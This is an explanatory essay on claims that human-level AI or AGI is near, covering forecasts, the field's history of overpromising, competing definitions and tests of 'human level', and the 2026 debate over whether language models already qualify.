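# Human-Level Artificial Intelligence as a Claim: The Grounds for Taking It Seriously and the Case Against

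## The claim and how its standing has changed

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can match people across the range of human abilities or jobs. Roughly the same goal is now more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions differ. Some authors require a machine that can do most paid work, and others require one that outdoes people at every task. In 2005 the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. A near-term claim is a prediction that such AI will arrive within about ten years of the statement. Scientists have been predicting machines that match human intelligence for about seventy years, and other people have replied for almost as long that the predictions do not deserve attention.

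In late 2026, informed estimates of when human-level AI will arrive span decades. OpenAI says that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the Astra model it released on 3 September, according to Musser in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, predicted at Davos in January that models would work at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, polled in the spring, was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

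Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed such forecasts for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and sorted the forecasters into three groups. One group, the "scaling maximalists", expect AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. They think scaling (more computing power, data and training of the same general kind) will produce AGI, with minor improvements along the way and AI systems helping to do the research. The review gives Amodei as an example.

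"Paradigm shift advocates" think that deep learning, the training of the large artificial neural networks behind current systems, is a sound foundation for AGI but not enough by itself. Those who think a few targeted inventions would be enough expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and those who think it needs a more radical departure expect it in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is in this group. He argues that models which produce text piece by piece have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. Although he is known as a critic, his own forecast is close to a near-term one. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities.

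"Economic skeptics" doubt that AGI would change the economy quickly once it existed. They expect the transformation in the 2040s or later, because factories, regulation, reorganisation and political resistance all take time. Someone in this group can agree with Amodei about the technology, so the three groups do not fall on a single scale from early to late.

The sorting is only a guide to arguments. Sarma and colleagues call the groups ideal types, did not count how many people belong to each, and do not present their work as a systematic review. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised. None of the three groups holds that AGI is already here. The review appeared in April, five months before Astra.

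### The four parts of a claim

A claim of this kind has a target, a date, a degree of confidence and grounds. Amodei's target, for example, is a set of models that perform like Nobel laureates in several fields, and his date is one to two years from January 2026. His grounds, as Sarma and colleagues summarise them, are a feedback loop in which models that can program and do research well build their own successors. His degree of confidence is harder to determine. In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which would not be proved wrong even if it arrived in 2035.

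A critic may go after any of the four, and it matters which.

Musser observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. So two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether the claim has come true. Other disagreements are only apparent. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is forecasting when a capability will exist and the second when it will spread.

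Critics can dispute the predicted date without disputing that machines will reach human level. LeCun, for example, thinks they will, but later than Amodei predicts. Someone can also accept 2030 as the best single guess and still object to the confidence of a company or government that plans as if no other year were possible.

Attacks on the grounds for the claim are the most common, and the easiest to read too much into. If the grounds fail, the claim loses its support but could still be true, and a critic who wants to say "it will not happen" needs separate grounds for saying so. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) makes the same point by counting impossibility arguments as predictions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, predicts that every perpetual motion machine will fail. "No computer will ever think" is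 likewise a forecast about every computer anyone will build, and it needs a target and grounds just as Amodei's forecast does.

A speaker can also change one part of the claim to protect another. If the predicted date is slipping, they can lower the standard for what counts as human-level, or say afterwards that they were never very confident.

### Kinds of grounds

Armstrong and colleagues loosely sorted the ways people make predictions about AI into causal models, non-causal models, the outside view, philosophical arguments, expert judgement, and non-expert judgement. Most real predictions mix several of these.

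A causal model sets out what influences what, so changing the inputs changes the result. Physics uses models of this kind. In AI, the researcher Tom Davidson built one that uses the rate at which AI can replace human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency to produce a range of estimates for how quickly AI would move from human level to well beyond it. Anyone who disagrees with the result can identify which input they dispute.

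A model without causes only extends a pattern. The standard example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which worked for decades. People could use it without knowing why the doubling happened, but the model had few parts they could check when they asked whether the doubling would continue.

Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, before looking at its details. The conclusion depends on which cases count as similar. The inventor Ray Kurzweil noticed that hard disks, networks and pixels had all improved exponentially, put AI in the same class, and concluded that it would improve exponentially too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the same method in a 1965 RAND paper that compared AI research to alchemy. He looked at earlier AI projects, saw early success followed by grand claims, then unexpected difficulty and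 disappointment, and concluded that the optimism of his own day would fade too. Armstrong and colleagues remark that people who use the outside view rarely justify their grouping beyond saying that it looks plausible.

Philosophers have tried to settle the question from the nature of minds or machines. In 1961 John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Lucas held that a machine is such a system and that people can see the truth of statements it cannot prove, so no machine can equal a mind. Armstrong and colleagues find that this argument tacitly assumes a program running on a real computer is more like an ideal logician than like a fallible human being.

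Expert judgement fills the gaps that the other grounds leave, and these gaps are often larger than they look. Suppose an expert says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed, and uses Moore's law to estimate the year. Moore's law is a measured trend, but the claim that this speed is enough for AI is the expert's own judgement, and the forecast is no more reliable than that judgement. Experts judge best when they get quick feedback on their errors, and people who predict when AI will arrive get almost none.

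Armstrong and colleagues give non-experts no such benefit of the doubt and judge their predictions on the argument alone. They recommend imagining that someone else had written the prediction, say the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and checking whether it seems just as convincing. Their list of non-experts includes chief executives, which made more sense in 2014 than it does now. Amodei is a chief executive and also a co-author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws that many optimists rely on. His case belongs under expert judgement, with the added difficulty that his company sells AI.

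They also draw a distinction that applies across the whole list, between goals that can be reached by grind, the steady application of work and money, and goals that need insight, an idea nobody has yet had. Grind is fairly predictable, but nobody can say when an insight will come. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has been open for more than 150 years despite the work of a great many people, and nobody knows when a mathematician will prove it. Scaling maximalists are in effect betting that the rest of the way to AGI needs only grind, while paradigm shift advocates are betting that it also needs some insight. If the paradigm shift advocates are right, any predicted date for AGI, early or late, should have very wide error bars.

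### From the Dartmouth workshop to government planning

The claim's early proponents had excellent credentials. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Ten men would spend two months working on making machines use language, form concepts, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. The proposers expected a significant advance on at least one of these. Armstrong and colleagues judge that a careful observer at the time would have had good reason to trust the four, because they had worked with computers from the early days and had a long record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked.

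In the next decade, mainstream researchers began to predict when machines would reach human level. Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

The most damaging official verdict came from Britain. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research, asked the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. He spent two months on it. Lighthill (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and building robots, which was the "bridge" between the other two. He found respectable if disappointing results in the first two and very little in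 the bridge, which was supposed to make AI a single science.

Lighthill's general diagnosis was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine a set of items grows very rapidly as the set gets larger. Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) gives 181,440 reachable positions for the sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles and about 7.8 × 10²⁴ for the one with twenty-four. A method that tries every position works on the small puzzle but is useless on the large one, and Lighthill thought that much of AI's early success had been on small problems.

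Lighthill also argued that the field's earlier predictions should be compared with its performance before new ones were believed. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He was right to doubt those two dates. His own forecasts were less successful, since he thought that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". His report led the British academic establishment, including the body that funded AI, to lose confidence in the field for almost a decade.

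McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main subject, the study of how information and problem solving are structured, whether the solver is made of neurons or transistors. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" was a device for reducing it. Later work supports him on this second point. In 1996 Richard Korf and a co-author reported the first optimal solutions to random instances of the twenty-four-tile puzzle, which they found with a better heuristic.

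McCarthy also conceded that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had been wrong to believe that any knowledge could be fitted into them, and that their published predictions of what computers would achieve by when had been mistaken. He asked their successors to express their hopes "in a more guarded form", with less confidence about dates, but he did not give up the goal. He himself had an unsettled £250 bet that chess programs would do better than a good amateur by 1978. Nilsson records that the chess master David Levy won the bet in August 1978 by beating the reigning computer champion with three wins, one loss and one draw.

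The pattern repeated in the 1980s. Businesses and government agencies expected far too much of AI, partly because, according to Nilsson, researchers had reason to make exaggerated promises. In the "AI winter" that followed, DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its spending on basic AI and strategic computing from $47 million in 1987 to $31 million in 1989. Nilsson has a personal stake in this history because one of the cancelled projects was his, but the budget figures do not depend on his account.

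Over these years many researchers scaled back their goals and stopped talking about human-level AI. Ben Goertzel, one of the few who continued, told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who spoke of building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". He may exaggerate the idea's unpopularity because he was one of its supporters, but his recollection fits the funding history and Nilsson's account. At first, "AGI" was the term used by this small group, who wanted the field to be ambitious again.

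Between about 2004 and 2007, human-level AI became a respectable goal again among senior figures. Nilsson proposed his employment test. McCarthy, by then one of the last surviving Dartmouth organisers, said that human-level AI might take five years or five hundred. That range is nearly useless as a forecast, but it is about as cautious as he had once asked others to be. It shows that a researcher can take the goal seriously without making any near-term claim.

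After 2022, the claim became part of company plans and government business. In 2024, RAND ran exercises in which participants responded to the arrival of AGI. Their policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

Sarma and colleagues now want officials to treat AGI as defence planners treat an attack on Taiwan, by preparing responses without waiting for agreement on how likely it is. This is a considerably lower standard than the old one, which required people to believe a claim before acting on it. Under their standard, a scenario only has to be plausible, have serious consequences and require preparation. But officials cannot prepare for every scenario that would be serious, so they still need to examine the grounds for expecting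 AGI to decide whether it is plausible enough to prepare for.

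## What would count as human level

For decades the usual standard for human-level AI was the Turing test, in which a judge talks with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which nobody could define well enough to answer. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, written for AI Magazine in 2005, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with the employment test.

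A program passes Turing's test by fooling people into thinking it is human. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) contrasts this with Nilsson's interest in whether a machine can do the useful things that people do. A program can improve its chances of passing by dodging awkward questions, a skill of little use to an employer. The test is also pass or fail, so a researcher whose program fails learns almost nothing about how far it has to go.

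### The employment test

Nilsson wrote that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", in a passage that the Foresight Institute, an American technology non-profit, quotes at length. Measuring what fraction of those jobs machines can do requires a list. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) told a Stanford class that his examples came from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. If machines could do 300 out of 1,500, they would score 20%. Someone who thinks human-level AI is close can therefore name a score and a year, and a critic can check the claim against the list.

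His sample of 22 jobs includes computer programmer, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper and hand packer. The score depends on how one weights the jobs. If every occupation counts once, geographers matter as much as retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. Weighting by number of workers or by wages would give a different fraction.

Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those things. But they do them collectively. No single person could do all 22 jobs well, let alone 1,500, so any individual would fail the test. *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, admits that this is a bit unfair. It replies that many unusually able people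 could qualify for nearly any of these jobs given a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with general intelligence could train itself much faster. MIRI would make the test concrete by giving the machine a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence.

Nilsson also changed the test partway through his article. He thought many of today's jobs would disappear, as buggy-whip making did, so he decided that a job counts if it could be automated, even if nobody has automated it. The test therefore measures capability, regardless of how quickly employers adopt the machines.

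In the article's abstract, he argues that researchers should build general-purpose systems that people can teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than chase the score by writing one program per job. Such a system would start with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the abstract in full.

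The reason is clearest in a challenge Nilsson posed in 1996. A robot has to run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without returning to the factory to be reprogrammed. It must do, or learn to do from instruction, anything its users could reasonably expect of a robot with that body. Its builders cannot write a program for every task because they do not know what the people in the building will ask for. Nilsson cited Turing's idea of building a child-like program and educating it, and Minsky's warning that a learning system needs a graded series of problems before it can handle hard ones.

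A set of programs could pass the employment test without satisfying this preference, since 1,500 separate programs, each built for one occupation, would score 100%. MIRI describes a similar "Kludge AI", which combines the best narrow programs, and denies that it would have general intelligence, because it might be unable to apply what it learned in one field to another. The difference is irrelevant to a paralegal who has lost her job to one of the 1,500 programs, but it matters a great deal for forecasting, because the kludge's builders would have to write a new program for a new occupation, while Nilsson's system would need only some lessons.

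*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises a further objection, that Nilsson counts visible, paid jobs and ignores unpaid and unnoticed work. Researchers who study automation often split an occupation into tasks and treat it as replaceable once software can do more than some fairly arbitrary share of them. For a receptionist, this method may miss work that nobody wrote down. The objection weakens this method more than it weakens Nilsson's own criterion, since an employer who finds that the unnoticed work is not getting done will hardly call the machine's performance acceptable. But Nilsson's criterion still leaves out work that nobody pays for, such as parents raising their own children.

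### Other standards

Several proposals replace the long list with a single task. In the coffee test, based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar American house, find the coffee machine and the coffee, and make a cup. In Goertzel's robot student test, a robot must enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree. MIRI lists the tests in rough order of difficulty, from the Turing test to the employment test. The Foresight Institute notes that the job of housekeeping cleaner, one of the 22 jobs, already includes the skill that the coffee test measures.

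Any single-task test assumes that only general intelligence could pass it, and that assumption has a poor record. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring machines "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence. Chess programs later surpassed the best human players but could do nothing else. MIRI gives the driverless car as another example. It might have looked like proof of general intelligence in the 1960s, but Google's engineers got theirs to work partly by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand. Critics of AI, who are often accused of moving the goalposts, had good reason to move them in cases like these, because the achievement turned out not to require general intelligence.

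Researchers who survey AI experts use a much stricter standard than Nilsson's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nilsson required only acceptable work and set no condition on price. A machine that did every job passably at ten times a worker's wage would score 100% on his test but fall well short of HLMI. Forecasts also shift with small changes of wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the experts' forecast reached even odds in 2047 when the question was about all tasks and in 2116 when it was about all occupations.

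If "human level" means matching people at every skill, the first human-level machine would look superhuman, according to AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies AI forecasting. Machines are already far better than people at some things, so by the time one catches up on its weakest skill, it will be far above human level on many others. AI Impacts also considers a looser reading, in which the machine is competitive with a person overall and makes up for missing skills with exceptional ones, but notes that this is hard to define in a meaningful way.

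Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) handles unevenness by grading depth and breadth separately. Depth is measured in percentiles of skilled adults, so "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. Breadth covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. According to Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the framework placed leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and kept the usual meaning of AGI for the "Competent" level, which no public system had reached. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, rejects performance as the measure. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, so a machine that does a job superbly after seeing a million examples may still rate as having little intelligence.

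Adams and colleagues settled for Nilsson's goal because they thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a measure. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current methods.

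To turn the definition into a number, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from over a century of studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. It gives them ten broad abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving old ones accurately
- vision
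- hearing
- speed

Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Of the 30 points gained, 7 came from reasoning and 6 each from mathematics and hearing. None came from storage, retrieval or speed, and both models scored zero on storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples rather than setting fixed questions, and they leave people to grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the answers, but two graders can reach different totals. The top mark is also more demanding than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. It represents someone who has mastered all ten areas, so many people with degrees would presumably miss it.

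Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still gets 9 points, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They say that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, raises the more basic worry that designers of human tests assume everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A person who can recite a long list of digits can usually also remember yesterday, so examiners don't need to check, but they would need to check a machine. The ten-part battery addresses this worry better than an ordinary exam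 would because it tests many of those features directly, though it can test only the ones its designers thought of.

Companies tend to prefer economic standards. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is stricter than the employment test on quality, because the machine has to outperform people, but looser on coverage, because "most" allows exceptions that the charter does not name. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can make billions too. Profit also depends on competition and prices, so the same machine might count as AGI if its maker had a monopoly but not if it had many competitors.

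People who bet on the question need terms that a judge can apply. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a broader bet at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks and gave AI until the end of 2027 to manage eight:

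- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately
- do the same with a new novel
- write engaging short biographies without inventions
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
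- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that software can check

In the bet between Marcus and Brundage, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight of the listed tasks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Some of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize, which most people could not produce, so parts of the list are well above human level. The tasks are also all intellectual, so a machine could win the bet for Brundage without being able to do physical tasks such as making coffee.

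### One system against all the standards

A hypothetical system proves theorems and writes large programs better than most professionals. It also converses and writes well, and it can see and hear. But it has no body, and it forgets everything at the end of each session, so it cannot learn on the job.

| Standard | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Could pass | One conversation requires no body and no memory of earlier ones |
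| Coffee test | Fails | No body |
| Robot student test | Fails | A degree takes years of retained learning |
| Employment test | A fraction, probably well under half | Manual jobs, and jobs that build on past contact |
| High-level machine intelligence | Fails | "Every task" includes manual ones |
| *Levels of AGI* | Falls short of "Competent" | Learning new skills is among the required tasks |
| Chollet's definition | Unclear | It may learn quickly within a session but keeps nothing |
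| Hendrycks and colleagues | At most 90% | Zero for memory storage, no penalty for having no body |
| OpenAI's charter | Open to argument | Whether desk work alone amounts to "most" valuable work |
| $100 billion in profit | Could pass | Software sells well |
| Marcus and Brundage | Two tasks fairly clearly, eight needed | Code and proofs are only two of the ten |

Nine of Nilsson's 22 jobs are plainly manual, from roofer's helper to hand packer. Eight consist mostly of talk, text and figures: programmer, paralegal, proofreader, financial examiner, geographer, marriage counsellor, convention planner, and procurement and sales engineer. The other five, such as receptionist and lodging manager, are a mixture. The system's employment score could therefore reach 8 out of 22 (36%), or 13 out of 22 (59%) if employers give the physical part of the mixed jobs to someone else.

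Its poor memory lowers the score further, because some jobs, such as marriage counselling, require remembering clients between appointments. Memory matters less for a proofreader, who can do the work without remembering last week's manuscript.

Engineers could help by saving notes on each couple and feeding them back in at the start of the next session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion", in which a strength (here a large working memory) compensates for a weakness. They argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Their scale gives the workaround no credit for memory storage, while Nilsson's gives it full credit if the clients are satisfied, because he judges only the work. So the two standards can diverge further as the workarounds improve.

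Aguilera Briones similarly tested a real claim against several definitions of AGI. The claim was that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held up under a definition based on task performance but failed under three others, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry little weight today. The disagreement among them is harder to dismiss, because every definition was applied to the same evidence.

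### Whether there is a target at all

Some critics conclude that "AGI" does not name a goal anyone could reach or miss. In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the word creates an illusion of consensus among researchers who are pursuing different goals, and that these researchers never have to defend the values behind their choice. The paper recommends that they name specific goals and argue for those. Aguilera Briones makes a related point using the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, a term such as "art" that describes and praises at once. People who disagree about what deserves the praise will go on disagreeing however much they learn about the facts.

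LeCun objects to the word "general". He holds that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that people don't notice because most of the problems they can think of are ones their minds can handle. If he is right, a machine with human-like intelligence would not be general. This is a good argument against the term "artificial general intelligence", but a much weaker one against the claim about human-level AI, since "human level" refers to the range of things people can do, however narrow that range may be.

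The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to "intelligence" instead. In an exchange on Scott Aaronson's blog, he defends general intelligence as a measure of how people differ but calls it completely irrelevant to AI. Psychologists devised it to compare humans, who all fall within a restricted range, and he sees no theory that would extend it to machines. This objection applies to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose ten abilities come from the same tradition of mental testing, but not to Nilsson, because an employer needs no theory of intelligence to check whether a machine has done a job such as washing dishes.

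One reply to all of these critics is that a concept can be useful even if its border is vague. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men plainly are. A machine that could do all 1,500 jobs, cheaply and without help, would satisfy nearly every standard in the table, while a chess computer satisfies none. MIRI adds that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars long before they had precise definitions of either. This is enough to show that the claim has content, but it helps less with predicting a date, because machines could spend many years in the border region.

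In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI capability will be as obvious a turning point as the first nuclear explosion, because they, like the economic skeptics, expect adoption to take decades. On their view, little would change at the moment AI met even a perfectly precise definition of AGI.

A forecaster can answer by choosing a narrower milestone for its consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues define several. "Recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research and development and create markedly better systems without human input. "Replacement AI" could do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. An AI able to engineer a pandemic, or to run a sophisticated cyber campaign against a power grid, could come before AGI and would matter regardless. Recursive AI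 is the most direct answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, since it could speed up research inside a single company before the wider economy had adopted it. How much it would speed up research is an empirical question that people can investigate.

Some forecasters already work this way. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts when an "automated coder" will be able to replace an AI company's human programmers. Such a milestone is easier to check than AGI but covers much less, since a company could replace all its programmers and still need people for physical work such as washing dishes.

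## Whether human level has already been reached

Some people think AGI has already arrived, and they were arguing this several generations of models ago. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* likened the leading models of its day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that many people count as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were much faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general, and the essay claimed that language models were too.

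In February 2026, four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in Nature that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They were Eddy Keming Chen (philosophy), Mikhail Belkin (machine learning), Leon Bergen (linguistics) and David Danks (data science and philosophy).

### The argument from human beings

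Chen and colleagues assume that human beings have general intelligence, and they refuse to demand more of a machine than of a person. Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the article, lists four things that they think general intelligence does not require:

- perfection, because even experts have gaps in their own fields
- mastery of every subject, because nobody has it
- a human way of thinking, because the brain is only one possible design
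- abilities beyond the human range, because that would be superintelligence

They do require breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but has no breadth. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one.

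Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three levels of difficulty. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test covers. In March 2025, other researchers at San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real humans. The expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the expert level. They do not require the superhuman level, since few people reach it and nobody concludes that everyone else lacks general intelligence.

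Much of the article answers objections. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes several of the answers at length. One objection is that models "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently. Another objection is that a child can learn a concept from a few examples, while a model needs vast amounts of data. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a year.

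The chess reply works only for skills that a system already has, but Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new ones.

Critics also say that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues call this a bias towards humans. They argue that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to them by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story, commenting on the site, points out that the article begins with a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and that some of those tasks involve controlling a body. It is odd to define AGI by what humans can do and then dismiss one of those things as a human-centred demand. The word "almost" allows some exceptions, though perhaps not every task that involves movement.

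On autonomy, they compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, objected that forming new goals in new situations may well be part of general intelligence, and that the comparison doesn't rule this out. Employers might care less, since they set most of the goals, but even a receptionist has to notice what needs doing next.

### What the critics dispute

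In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that the models do well on tests but deny that this amounts to general intelligence. The essay is the longer version of a reply they published in *Nature*.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI, which they say originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who equated intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in many environments. *Turing cycles (2026)*, a blog post about the Nature article, likewise criticizes it for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". But the history is less clear-cut than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. Nilsson's employment test, which measures only whether machines do the work acceptably,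 came two years before Legg and Hutter's paper.

Their case against tests is stronger. Benchmarks, the standard problem sets used to compare models, isolate narrow skills, and companies increasingly train on them or on closely similar material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical research in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, which suggests that the models were relying on something other than the medical content. The same models became unstable when conditions changed slightly.

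They also argue that the right answer can come from the wrong process. Psychologists in the 1960s trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the birds succeeded even with pictures they had never seen. Few would say that the pigeons could reason flexibly. They also describe a more recent experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final classifications often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was explicit in the input.

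The news experiment is more useful than the pigeon example because it identifies a difference in process that also shows up in behaviour. Anyone relying on the ratings would want to know which ones were unreliable. So a critic who cares about process can often turn the objection into a harder test.

Other critics think that no test of behaviour would be enough to show intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing on Daily Nous, imagined an enormous look-up table that holds a suitable reply to everything anyone could type. It would pass any conversational test without being intelligent. Chen and colleagues can reply that they treat behaviour as evidence, as people do when they judge one another, and that evidence need not be infallible. Maudlin answers that people also know how other people came to behave as they do. A grocery shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but not if they know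 that manufacturers have been filling the shelves with convincing imitations.

Salvaggio (2026) similarly objects in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that using the same tests to build a system and to judge it is circular. This is a good reason to distrust familiar tests, but the objection is much weaker for problems the builders have never seen.

Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, arguing that the known mechanism of an LLM, statistical optimisation for predicting the next piece of text, already explains its behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. To establish AGI, he requires behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. This standard is too strict because any machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism, so no machine whose workings people understood could ever qualify. By the same standard, humans would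 no longer count as intelligent once neuroscience had fully explained the brain. Knowing how engineers trained a model also falls far short of knowing how it solves a given problem. Bergen himself says that researchers do not understand why they were successful.

Chen and colleagues and their main critics agree that breadth is necessary and that the models perform well on expert tests but make strange mistakes. They disagree partly about the standard of comparison. Serious gaps may be acceptable if the standard is an individual person, because people have them too, but the same gaps may be disqualifying if the standard is robust competence in unfamiliar conditions. David Duffy, another Daily Nous commenter, compares the models' poor recall of past conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and does not think people with the disorder lack general intelligence.

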